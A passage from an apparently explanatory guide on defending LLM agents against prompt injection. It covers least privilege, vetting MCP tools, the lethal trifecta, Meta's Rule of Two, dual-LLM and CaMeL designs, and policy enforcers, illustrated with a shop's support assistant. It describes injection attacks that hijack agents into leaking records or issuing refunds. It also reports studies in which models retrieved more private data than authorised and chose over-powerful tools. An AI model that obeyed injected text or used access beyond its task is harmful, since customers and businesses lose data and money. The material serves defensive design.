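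Tool choices got worse when calls failed. The researchers had the narrow tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. GPT-5.2 used a broad tool first in 5 cases, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35, with a third narrow tool still untried. Prompt instructions gave only limited protection once calls began to fail. An outage in the shop's order database could therefore lead the assistant to turn to its most powerful tools even when nobody is attacking it.

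*FORTIS* (2026), a similar benchmark, identifies two patterns behind such choices. Models treat a request about several items as a reason to use a tool that covers everything, although repeated calls to a narrow tool would do. For example, an assistant could export the whole order table when a customer asks about three orders. Models also pick a stronger tool to get an optional feature that the narrow one lacks.

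Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, also found that all seven models they tested retrieved more private data than the user's request authorised, especially when the request was vague. The excess grew with the number of available tools, though less than proportionally, so removing tools reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Both this test and Yang's used simulated tasks, and newer models may choose better. If the shop leaves out the export tool, it doesn't have to rely on the model choosing well.

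### Vetting tools from other companies

Many companies connect ready-made tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to LLM applications on the same computer or over a network. A developer who connects an MCP server trusts its author with whatever the tools can reach.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions, because an update can change what a tool does. For example, a connector that only reads data may later be able to change it, and OpenAI advises keeping new functions switched off until their owner has reviewed them. The agencies also warn of malicious tools with names similar to those of legitimate ones. They recommend writing all tool descriptions in one neutral format, because models tend to choose tools with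 persuasive descriptions.

Reviewing each tool separately isn't enough. One tool that reads customer records and another that sends messages may each be acceptable alone, but together they can leak the records. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, states more generally that an attacker who manipulates the agent gains the combined powers of every tool the agent has loaded.

Automatic scanning catches some bad tools. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tests a scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The scanner's source code analysis caught both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, which it couldn't parse properly. Running those seven in an isolated environment and watching their behaviour exposed them all. A clean result from a scanner may therefore mean only that it couldn't read the code. The test included no safe servers,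 so it doesn't measure how often the scanner raises false alarms.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network connections a piece of software can use. It matters most for agents that run commands, because a command line is one of the most general tools an agent can have. OpenAI warns that a command line with unrestricted outbound access can bypass the controls on other tools. For example, an agent without an email tool could still post the customer list to a website. The developer can prevent this by listing the addresses that the application may contact and blocking the rest. For the shop, the list would include little more than the model provider, the order database and the payment service.

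Some outbound connections are easy to overlook. Simon Willison notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that loading an image can send data out, because the image's web address can contain text. If the shop's drafting screen loads remote images, a hijacked draft could include an image whose web address contains a customer's street and house number. That data would leave when an employee opened the draft, even if she never sent it.

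The agencies also advise running agents where they cannot write to the logs, so that a hijacked agent can't erase the evidence.

### The confused deputy

In the agencies' guidance, a company gives its procurement agent broad access to avoid delays and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then uses a minor tool in the agent's workflow to exploit its authority, making the agent a confused deputy.

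The minor tool couldn't approve a payment itself, but it could return text to the agent. The attacker put carefully worded requests in that text, and the agent altered contracts and paid out money.

Several ordinary measures would have interrupted this attack. If the component that read the tool's output had lacked access to payments, the attacker would have gained little. A second review of permissions might have removed access that the agent no longer needed. The finance system could also have required the name of the employee who requested each purchase, so that it had something to check besides the agent's credentials.

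In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has write access to every file on the company's devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. No software has been compromised, but the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

The usual remedy is to let an agent act for someone only within the permissions that the two of them share:

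allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions ∩ what the task requires

The symbol ∩ means that an action must belong to all three sets. The insider had no right to delete logs, so under this rule the agent couldn't have deleted them for him.

The formula doesn't quite fit the shop's refunds, because customers have no permission to issue refunds themselves, and the assistant exists partly to do for them what they can't do alone. The shop has to define separately what a customer may get by asking, and have ordinary code check each refund against that definition.

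### Filtering records before the model reads them

The formula works well for reading data. Rittenhouse and Johnson, in guidance described by Help Net Security, advise companies to use their existing access system to apply the user's permissions to the query itself. If a person can't open a record in the normal application, an agent acting for her shouldn't be able to retrieve it either.

If a query returns only the current customer's orders, a hijacked model has no other customer's orders to disclose. This protection is lost when the application fetches records freely and instructs the model, in the system prompt, to show each customer only her own. Other customers' records are then in the model's input, and they stay out of the reply only if the model follows that instruction.

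The same problem arises for a chatbot that serves several client companies. AWS warns that such a chatbot often logs in to its data stores through a single service account with broad access, so a user at one company might reach another company's data.

The filter works only if the shop correctly identifies who is asking. The code has to supply the customer's identity, because an attacker could trick the model into supplying another customer's number. An attacker can also forge the sender line of an email, so the shop needs to verify it, or ask the customer to log in, before the code releases an order history. If an employee's account can open every record, an assistant that acts for her can open them all too.

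### Two rules for combining powers

Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. He calls this combination a "lethal trifecta" because an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content telling the agent to collect the private data and send it out. An inbox counts as untrusted content, since anyone can write to it. A single tool can provide all three parts of the combination. The official connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could read public comments that an attacker had posted, open private code and publish the result.

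Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. He reports that vendors usually fixed their own products by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave, but they can't do this for users who assemble their own mix of tools.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

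- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three must not operate autonomously. It needs a person's approval, another reliable check, or a new session that contains none of the earlier text.

Meta illustrates these choices with an email assistant that a spam message could instruct to forward the user's inbox. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes untrusted input (A). Keeping it away from real data removes access to private information (B), and having a person approve each message to an unfamiliar recipient restricts external communication (C). An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose the ability to communicate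 externally before it gains that access.

Meta's rule forbids more than Willison's trifecta rule. An agent that reads email and deletes files but can't send anything lacks the third element of the trifecta, a way for data to leave. Meta's rule still applies if the files matter, because it counts deletion as a change of state. Willison welcomed this extension in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and acknowledged that his own rule covers only data theft.

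He also objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted text and changes things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any important system, so an agent without B can make changes only where they would do no serious damage, such as in a sandbox. Meta then relabelled the pairs "lower risk".

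With this reply, the rule holds, but it is much stricter than "choose two" suggests. The shop's refund tool counts as both B and C because it is a sensitive system and changes state. Any assistant that reads strangers' email and issues refunds unsupervised therefore breaks the rule, even if it never sees an order record.

Neither rule prevents harms that don't require the full combination. An assistant with no access to private data and no power to act can still give a customer false information that an attacker planted. One that reads only trusted mail can be hijacked through a colleague's stolen account, or can make a serious mistake without being attacked. Meta's limit applies per session, but stored memory can carry an injected instruction into later sessions. Meta says that its rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. Both rules are based not on experiments but on the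 reasoning that an attack fails if one of its necessary steps is impossible, which is sound as long as the developer has found every route.

### What the shop would give up

The simplest version of the support assistant breaks Meta's rule because it reads strangers' email, sees order records and issues refunds on its own. Willison's trifecta applies less clearly, because a member of staff reads each draft reply before sending it. If the shop later sent replies automatically, the assistant would have all three parts of the trifecta.

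| Power | Harm it enables | Cost of removing it | Cost of splitting it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read incoming email | A stranger's instructions reach the model | Customers must fill in a fixed form | One component reduces the email to an order number and a reason, and details of the complaint are lost |
| Look up orders | Exposes addresses and purchases | The assistant can explain the returns policy but can't locate a parcel | A separate component passes on only the delivery status, so replies are less specific |
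| Send replies | Carries data out and makes false promises in the shop's name | Staff must send every reply | Code sends standard replies automatically, and unusual cases wait for staff |
| Issue refunds | Pays out on false claims | Staff must issue every refund | A component that never sees the email applies the policy, and can't weigh unusual circumstances |
| Keep notes on customers | Brings an injected instruction back weeks later | Customers must repeat themselves | Code stores only fixed fields, such as order numbers |

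Splitting capabilities between components usually sacrifices less functionality than removing them, but it protects the shop only if the data passed between components can't carry instructions. If one component reads email and passes a free-text summary to another, the summary may include an attacker's instructions.

Supervision also takes staff time. If one in ten of the shop's 5,000 daily emails asks for a refund and each approval takes a minute, approvals would take more than eight hours a day.

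### Where the approach runs into trouble

Useful work often requires combinations that the rules forbid. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) used 100 ordinary requests that needed an average of 5.67 tools each, drawn from 122 sensitive tools on ten real MCP servers. The study also ran 50 attacks designed to misuse those privileges. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that chose each step as they went and 79.05% against agents that planned first. These averages shouldn't be applied to any particular model, but they show how often attacks can succeed when an agent has every privilege it might need.

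Meta concedes that its rule doesn't suit some uses that people want, such as background tasks in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. OpenAI warns that employees may turn to tools that nobody governs if controls make legitimate work difficult.

Permissions also widen over time. According to *MCP-38* (2026), new features on MCP servers bring requests for more access, and nobody withdraws the permissions when a feature is retired. Adding a permission fixes a visible problem, while removing one brings no immediate benefit and might break something. Partly for this reason, OpenAI prefers temporary grants to permanent ones. If the shop lets its assistant see supplier invoices during a busy month, that access should expire automatically at the end of the month.

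Access that is right for a person can be too broad for an agent. AWS notes that developers often have wide permissions because their company relies on their judgment, and that an agent that inherits those permissions acts at machine speed without that judgment. An employee at the shop might be allowed to open any order and look at 80 in a day. An agent with the same permission, reading ten records a second, could copy all 40,000 orders in just over an hour. With a limit of 200 lookups an hour, copying them would take more than eight days, which would give staff time to notice. Ordinary permission lists specify which records someone may open but not how many, so the shop would have to add that limit.

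### How over-permissioned deployed systems are

The clearest comparison of permissions granted with permissions needed comes from ordinary cloud software. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) analysed serverless applications, small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. On average, developers had granted each application 418.75 permissions, about 270 times the 1.55 it needed. These programs follow fixed code, so a researcher can work out what they need by reading it. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, so its needs are harder to determine, and developers probably grant it more permissions as a result.

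The evidence on agents themselves is less direct. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined 21 research papers and open-source systems, along with five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer users a choice between constant permission requests and an AI guardrail that users couldn't always control. Most of these agents let users edit or revoke earlier permissions, but few of the research systems did.

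Researchers have more thoroughly measured the servers that supply agents' tools. An early count, *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025), found that 613 of 2,562 MCP applications used functions that could put files at risk. Some of those applications must have needed these functions, so the count doesn't measure how many had unnecessary access.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) located 7,973 live servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in, and 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys. The remaining 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found a higher share without OAuth in a smaller sample, 380 of 414 servers. Across a wider pool of 640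 servers, it counted 687 tools that advertised the ability to run operating-system commands with no login.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the unprotected servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, so many of these servers expose nothing important. Among the protected servers, all 119 OAuth servers that they could test fully had at least one flaw, but they had to leave out 316 others because of strict corporate access controls, and those may well be better defended.

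One company connected a server to its customer database for internal use and forgot to require a login, so anyone who found the server could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home addresses. Careful limits on the company's own agent would not have prevented this, because a stranger could call the server's tools directly.

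## Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Limiting the support assistant's access does not control how it uses the access it still has. It has to issue some refunds, and a customer's email can still cause the model to issue the wrong one. Designers can prevent this by keeping the email's text from the component that chooses the action, or by passing it on only in a form too restricted to contain an instruction.

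*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the agent must have no tool that could corrupt or leak data. Its output must also be safe for whatever uses it next, so it can't include a link that leaks private data or text that would misdirect the agent later.

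Taken literally, this principle would rule out the shop's refunds, because a customer's email should be able to lead to a refund. The shop can satisfy the principle by treating the email as a claim and using ordinary code to check it against the shop's own records.

The researchers, from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, describe six patterns that apply the principle. In all six, they assume that an attacker can fool the model. The patterns differ in which component reads the untrusted text and what that component can pass on.

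### Fixed choices and fixed plans

In the *action selector* pattern, the model reads a request and picks an action from a list the developers wrote in advance. Ordinary code carries out the action and shows the user the result, which never goes back to the model. A customer service chatbot might choose between linking to the customer's last order, opening the password settings and opening the payment settings. Text that an attacker plants in an order record can't affect the choice, because the model doesn't read order records. An attacker who writes the request can still make the model pick the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe for anyone who can send a request to trigger.

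*Plan then execute* lets the model see tool results but fixes the sequence of actions first. Before the application fetches any outside data, the model reads the user's request, which this pattern assumes is trustworthy, and lists the tool calls it will make. The model can later use the fetched data to fill in the details of those calls, but the application blocks any call that isn't in the plan.

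For example, a user asks an assistant with access to her email and calendar to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe. The plan has two steps: read today's calendar, then send an email to john.doe@company.com. Anyone who can send her a calendar invitation can put text in front of the model. That text can't redirect the schedule to a competitor, because the plan has already fixed the recipient. But the model writes the body of the email after reading the calendar, so an instruction in the invitation could make it replace the schedule with a fraudulent request that John approve an invoice, sent from the user's real account.

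A plan protects less when its steps are broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies a user's files and has committed to two commands, one to search for files and one to move them. An injected instruction could still make the assistant search for confidential files and move them to a public drive.

The garden shop has a more basic problem with this pattern. The only request its assistant receives is the customer's email, which is also the text it can't trust, so the shop's developers would have to write the plan themselves.

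### Isolating the model that reads

In the *map-reduce* pattern, the application gives each document to a separate, isolated model call that can't take harmful actions, then combines the answers. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model call checks each file and returns only yes or no, and a second stage emails the matching files.

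Instructions hidden in a malicious file can cause that file to be marked as an invoice, but they can't affect how the application treats any other file. An attacker could get the same result by making the file look like an invoice. This limit holds only if the second stage works from the yes-or-no answers. If a model in that stage opened the matching files to write a covering note, a model that can send email would be reading the injected text.

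The *dual LLM* pattern is more general. Willison (2023) proposed it in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, two years before the list of six appeared. A privileged model takes instructions from the user and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between the two models.

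The privileged model refers to values it never sees by name. When a user asks for a summary of her latest email, the process runs as follows:

1. The privileged model requests the latest email and names the result $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller replaces the name with the text of the email, sends it to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
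5. The privileged model requests that the user see $VAR2, and the controller displays the summary.

The privileged model has read only the user's request and two names, so an instruction in the email could not have affected it. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

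The pattern protects the sequence of actions but not the values they use. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) relays an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says his address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker. John Doe's address was safe because the plan fixed it in advance, whereas the assistant has to look up Bob's.

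Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". The design makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats it. An attacker could also use a hijacked summary to ask the user to copy private text into a website, and separating the models doesn't prevent that.

### Programs and shortened prompts

In *code then execute*, the privileged model writes a short program instead of a list of steps. To send the schedule, the program would read the calendar, call a model without tools to format the entries, and email the result to John. A program can include loops and conditions, and the software that runs it can track where each value came from. Google DeepMind's CaMeL implements this pattern.

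The attacker can still change the body of John's email, because the formatting model reads the calendar. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker may also be able to choose which branch a plan takes if the branch depends on something from outside, such as an error message.

*Context minimisation* addresses attacks in the user's own request. The model turns the request into something narrow, such as a database query. The application then deletes the request from the model's input before the model writes its answer. In the researchers' example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. When the model writes the quote, its input includes the dealer's current offers but not the customer's instruction. The customer can still influence which offers the query finds.

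Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary with the same title as the paper, says he is somewhat confused by this pattern but takes it to be safe if no text from the request can come back with the data. Text can come back in one of the paper's own examples, a medical chatbot that condenses the patient's message into a summary of symptoms. An instruction in the message can survive in the summary after the application has deleted the message. Recording the symptoms in fixed fields with no free text prevents this.

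### Three of the ten case studies

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications. For each design, they reason about what it could still do and which attacks it would stop, but they report no task completion rates or attack success rates.

One application answers questions about a company's data by writing database queries and Python code. In the ordinary design, the model reads the results, checks whether they answer the question and tries again if they don't. But if outsiders can write to the database, the results may contain injected instructions. In the safer design, the generated code processes the results and the model never reads them. The model can still write a query and code to chart the results, but it can no longer check whether they answer the question. The Python code also needs a sandbox, because the person asking the question may be the attacker.

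A coding assistant that reads online documentation loses more, because the safest design leaves it without explanations or examples. In that design, a quarantined model converts the documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a name. Willison doubts that even this is safe, because an attacker could name a function run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance, which refers to a command that deletes files and, at 29 characters, fits within the limit.

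The case closest to the garden shop is a furniture retailer's chatbot, which answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. The retailer wrote the documents that the chatbot consults, so the main danger is the customer's message, which may include text that a scammer tricked the customer into pasting. One design uses a classifier to reject messages that aren't about furniture. An attacker can get past it by asking about a sofa and something else in the same message, because the classifier accepts or rejects the message as a whole. A stricter design compares each message with a list of approved requests and carries out the one that matches, but it blocks reasonable requests that nobody foresaw. The researchers also suggest deleting the customer's message before the model formats the reply.

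### The support assistant redesigned

The garden shop could combine the same two patterns, the action selector and context minimisation. One model reads the email and outputs an order number and one of five actions: send the returns policy, report the delivery status, request a refund, request a replacement or pass the email to staff. Code checks that the order belongs to the customer and that any refund meets the policy, then carries out the action. A second model call drafts the reply from the order record and the outcome, without seeing the email.

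The customer with the cracked handle still gets her $38 and a polite reply. The customer who asked for verse about tulips gets her delivery date in prose. A stranger who tells the assistant to refund every order placed this month gets, at most, a decision about one of his own orders. He can still lie about a cracked handle to seek a refund, as he could with an employee.

The developers would have to watch for text that customers wrote elsewhere. An order record may include delivery notes, and a customer could use them to give the second model instructions, so the code should leave that field out.

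The new assistant can no longer do several things that the old one could:

- Handle a conditional request. "Refund me unless the replacement can get here by Friday" requires the model to see a delivery date before it chooses an action.
- Find an order from a description, such as "the blue watering can I bought in spring".
- Answer a question outside the five actions, for example whether a spade can cope with heavy clay.
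- Weigh unusual circumstances, such as a customer who missed the thirty-day limit because she was in hospital.
- Respond to what the customer wrote. The second model can't apologise for a spoiled birthday present, because it doesn't know about the birthday.

These emails would go to staff. If they made up a fifth of the shop's 5,000 emails a day, staff would have 1,000 to answer. The shop could recover some of the lost functions by letting the first model pass on one more field too narrow to hold an instruction, such as the date by which the customer needs a replacement.

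### Letting a little information through

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general method. The quarantined model can pass on whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. The method also caps the length of any list of values so that an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers.

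The team built three agents this way. The first shops online, where a malicious review could steer it away from the right product. The quarantined model reads each review and rates from 0 to 10 how favourable and how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the number of reviews and the median scores, which a single review can barely change. The second agent arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined model reads the other person's messages and returns the proposed times, chosen from a list of slots.

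The defence did not make either agent less useful. The shopping agent completed 22.4% of its tasks with the defence and 21.8% without it, while the scheduling agent completed 91.0% and 90.0%. No attacks succeeded against the defended agents. Without the defence, attacks diverted the shopping agent in 31.7% of cases and made the scheduling agent leak its user's calendar in 63.0%.

The third agent, which repairs software from bug reports that anyone can submit, did lose usefulness. The quarantined model could pass on the type of bug and the files and lines to inspect, but not the reporter's description. Attack success fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%. Choosing the fields for this agent also took considerable testing. An attacker can still supply false values, such as the wrong file to inspect. Jacob and colleagues regard that as deception rather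 than prompt injection, but a shop that received false order numbers would still have to deal with the result.

Some of the same researchers later let short pieces of text through. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads everything, but the application never carries out the actions it proposes. It carries out only the actions of the Safe Agent, which can't read the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters, or 200 in one of the tests. The hint can be short because the two agents already share most of their information, and it only has to supply what the Safe Agent needs for its next step.

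The design relies on the assumption that a very short injection rarely works on a strong model. A second model also screens each hint for signs of an attack. Hu and colleagues tested the design on bug reports from real software projects and on two sets of simulated tasks. One set, AgentDojo, is a widely used benchmark covering office work, Slack messages, travel and banking.

| Tasks | Model | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
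|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | Dual LLM with no information passed back | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | No defence | 96.7% | 26.7% |
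| Customer records and finance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The comparisons slightly overstate Twin Agent's advantage. The dual LLM version fixed no bugs because its privileged model had no information about what the bug was, so almost any hint would have been an improvement. To save computing costs, the researchers allowed CaMeL three attempts per task instead of ten, and CaMeL's original paper reported about 35%. On AgentDojo, Twin Agent's score on the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, but gains on other tasks offset this drop in the average.

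The attacks in the table were fixed texts that were not adapted to the defence. Hu and colleagues also tried an attack designed for Twin Agent on the bug-fixing tasks. They used an automated attacker to write persuasive hints within the 100-character limit, then planted instructions in the bug reports for the Explore Agent to copy the hints out. In a separate check, the Explore Agent copied them every time. Across the full tasks, malicious hints got past the screening model in 57 of 232 cases. The Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those 57, or about one in five, which is 4.7% of all cases.

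The researchers reran those 11 tasks five times each and the attack never worked again, so they attribute its earlier successes to chance. But an attacker can file as many bug reports as he likes on a public project, so even an attack that rarely works could eventually succeed. The researchers left out a stronger attack that would adapt over several steps, because it was too expensive to run. Twin Agent costs about twice as much as the undefended agent, and its designers say it offers no formal guarantee.

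*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, a system from Microsoft researchers. It hides untrusted text behind variable names, as in Willison's design, but lets the planning model ask to read it. If the model reads the text, a person must approve each consequential action from then on. The model can instead ask the person to vouch for the text first, then carry on as before. If an email lists ten things to do, the person then makes one decision instead of ten. When no human help was available, Prudentia raised the completion rate on AgentDojo by up to 9% compared with the earlier system it builds on.

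However, vouching for a whole text is a bigger decision than approving one action. An employee who vouches for an email also vouches for any instructions hidden in it, such as white text on a white background.

### Whether general-purpose agents can be made secure

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on the current kind of language model. Such an agent has powerful tools and must carry out whatever task its user sets, often using data from strangers, so its developers can't list the acceptable actions in advance. Better models and detectors would make successful attacks rarer, but the researchers expect these defences to remain heuristic, so an attacker could still get around them. They advise companies to build agents for specific applications and to combine several patterns.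 Willison notes that giving up generality for security isn't a popular trade-off, and he trusts the paper more because it recommends this.

The main objection is that narrow agents give up much of what makes agents worth having. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which presents an automated attack, argues that designs with fixed plans "sacrifice the flexibility that makes LLM agents useful in practice". Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, describe an agent asked to plot last week's sales. It plans to fetch the figures from a web address that the billing service has since retired. A flexible agent would read the new documentation and switch to the new address, while one with a fixed plan would keep repeating a request that can't succeed. Debugging raises the same problem, because nobody can plan the repair before seeing which test fails.

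Xiang and colleagues add that standard tests hide this drawback, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or of permissions. They propose letting the agent revise its plan and having a model approve each revision based on a structured record of the proposed change, without seeing the raw text behind it. They concede that this design can't offer a complete guarantee. They aim to block crude attacks and make it difficult for any attack to succeed. They compare the agent to a human assistant, who may fall for a phishing email but wouldn't obey an instruction in an unrelated social media post.

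Neither group claims that an agent can revise its plans freely and still come with a security guarantee, so they disagree mainly about how much risk is acceptable. The comparison with human assistants is limited because an attack that works on a commercial model may work against every company that runs it. As with the model's own defences, whether an owner needs a guarantee depends on how much harm a single successful attack could do.

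How much less a narrow agent can do depends on the task. In tests by Jacob and colleagues, narrow agents did no worse at shopping and scheduling, but they fixed about a third fewer bugs. Twin Agent avoided that loss on a similar set of bugs, but only by letting free text through, which gave up the guarantee.

Some of the reported losses also come from an uneven comparison. Kolluri and colleagues note that defences with strict rules have appeared to reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Those studies counted a task as failed if the defended agent needed a person's approval, but they let the undefended agent act without approval. Companies that run undefended agents often require approval for consequential actions, so the real difference is smaller.

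The narrow design looks like the better choice for the garden shop. Most support emails probably concern a few subjects, and staff can answer the rest. The shop could also have a second, less restricted assistant read the unusual emails in full and draft answers for staff, provided it has no refund tool and no access to other customers' records. A company that wants an agent to repair unfamiliar software has no comparable list of routine cases, so it would lose much more by adopting the patterns in their strict form.

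## Rules enforced outside the model

In the redesigned support assistant, a model proposes a refund and ordinary code decides whether to pay it. Such code is a policy enforcer, which applies stated rules to allow or block each action the model proposes. It checks only whether the action is acceptable, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack, and clever wording in an email can affect its decision only by changing something it checks. The hard part is choosing the rules and getting the enforcer the information it needs to apply them.

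### The reference monitor

Policy enforcers derive from the reference monitor, which J. P. Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every access to a protected resource against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues list its three requirements: the system must always invoke it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to verify.

The shop can make sure every refund passes through the check by giving the payment service's password only to the refund code. If a developer later copies that password into a script for bulk refunds, some payments will bypass the check. To prevent tampering, the shop has to keep the refund limit out of any settings file the assistant can edit. It also has to protect the records the rules rely on, because an assistant that can change a delivery date can make an old order refundable. The rules also have to be short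 enough for someone to read in full.

### A policy for the refund tool

Xiang and colleagues define a policy as a function of a proposed step and the history of the run so far. It returns 1 if the step may go ahead and 0 if it may not:

π(step, history) ∈ {0, 1}

The shop's refund tool takes only an order number, so its policy could look like this:

```
function refund_policy(step, history):
    order = find_order(step.order_number)
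    if order exists
       and order.customer == history.logged_in_customer
       and order.days_since_delivery <= 30
       and order.price <= 50
       and order not in history.refunded_orders
       and history.refunds_this_month(order.customer) < 2:
        return ALLOW
    return BLOCK
```

The customer's identity comes from her login, and the price and delivery date come from the shop's records. The function blocks anything that fails a condition, including an order number that doesn't exist. A fuller version could also refer doubtful cases to staff.

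The policy needs the history because a request that was right the first time can be wrong when repeated. The function allows the $38 refund when the customer with the cracked handle asks for it, but blocks it if the model requests it again an hour later. The shop also has to record each refund as it approves it, or two requests that arrive at the same moment could both pass.

A customer who lies about a cracked handle can still collect up to $100 a month on his own orders, so the shop should set the limits with that loss in mind. The function also does not check that the customer asked for a refund, so if the model misreads a question about delivery and requests a refund, the shop pays it.

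*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that such gaps are hard to avoid because the same action can be legitimate in one context and a violation in another. In this framework, an action is secure only if the agent is pursuing an authorised objective, the action serves that objective, the instruction came from an authenticated source, and the data stays within its permitted boundaries. The refund function checks who the customer is and what she may receive, but it has no information about the agent's objective.

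### Labels and Biba's two rules

The refund function also can't determine where the order number came from. Information-flow control labels data by origin and confidentiality, keeps the labels attached as the application processes the data, and blocks flows that the labels forbid. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) attach two labels to each piece of data.

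The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. When the application combines several pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any piece is. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. Only someone who may read every piece may read the result:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the customer and staff may read an order record, but only staff may read a supplier's invoice. If the model drafts a reply after reading both, only staff may read the draft, and the code won't send it to the customer. This holds even if the draft mentions nothing from the invoice.

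In 1977 K. J. Biba published two rules that use integrity labels to protect data from improper changes. The reading rule lowers a program to the level of any less trustworthy data it reads. The writing rule bars a program from changing anything above its own level. An agent needs both rules to prevent a stranger's text from triggering a refund. With only the reading rule, the shop would know that the text had reached the model but would still pay, and the writing rule alone wouldn't stop the payment because the model would keep its trusted status after reading the text.

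The email about the cracked handle would pass through a system with these rules as follows:

1. The code loads the system prompt and the returns policy. Both are trusted, so the model's context, meaning everything it has read so far, starts out trusted.
2. The code adds the customer's email, which is untrusted. Under the reading rule, the context becomes untrusted too.
3. The model requests the record of order 4417. The request inherits the untrusted label, but the code allows it because a lookup changes nothing.
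4. The record arrives. The shop wrote it, but the code labels the result untrusted because an untrusted request selected it.
5. The model requests a $38 refund. Under the writing rule, only a trusted context can lead to a payment, so the code blocks the request.

The customer was honest and entitled to her money, but her email had the same label as a thief's, and the rules don't depend on what she wrote. Applied strictly, they would prevent the shop from ever paying a refund in response to an email.

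The usual solution is endorsement, in which a trusted person or check raises the label of a single value. The refund function can endorse an untrusted order number by accepting it only when the shop's own records support the refund.

### CaMeL: tags on every value

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which follows the code-then-execute pattern. An interpreter runs the program the model wrote and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy that developers wrote for that tool. According to Xiang and colleagues, the policy for payments is roughly that a transfer is allowed only if the user supplied the recipient and the recipient may see all the other details of the transfer.

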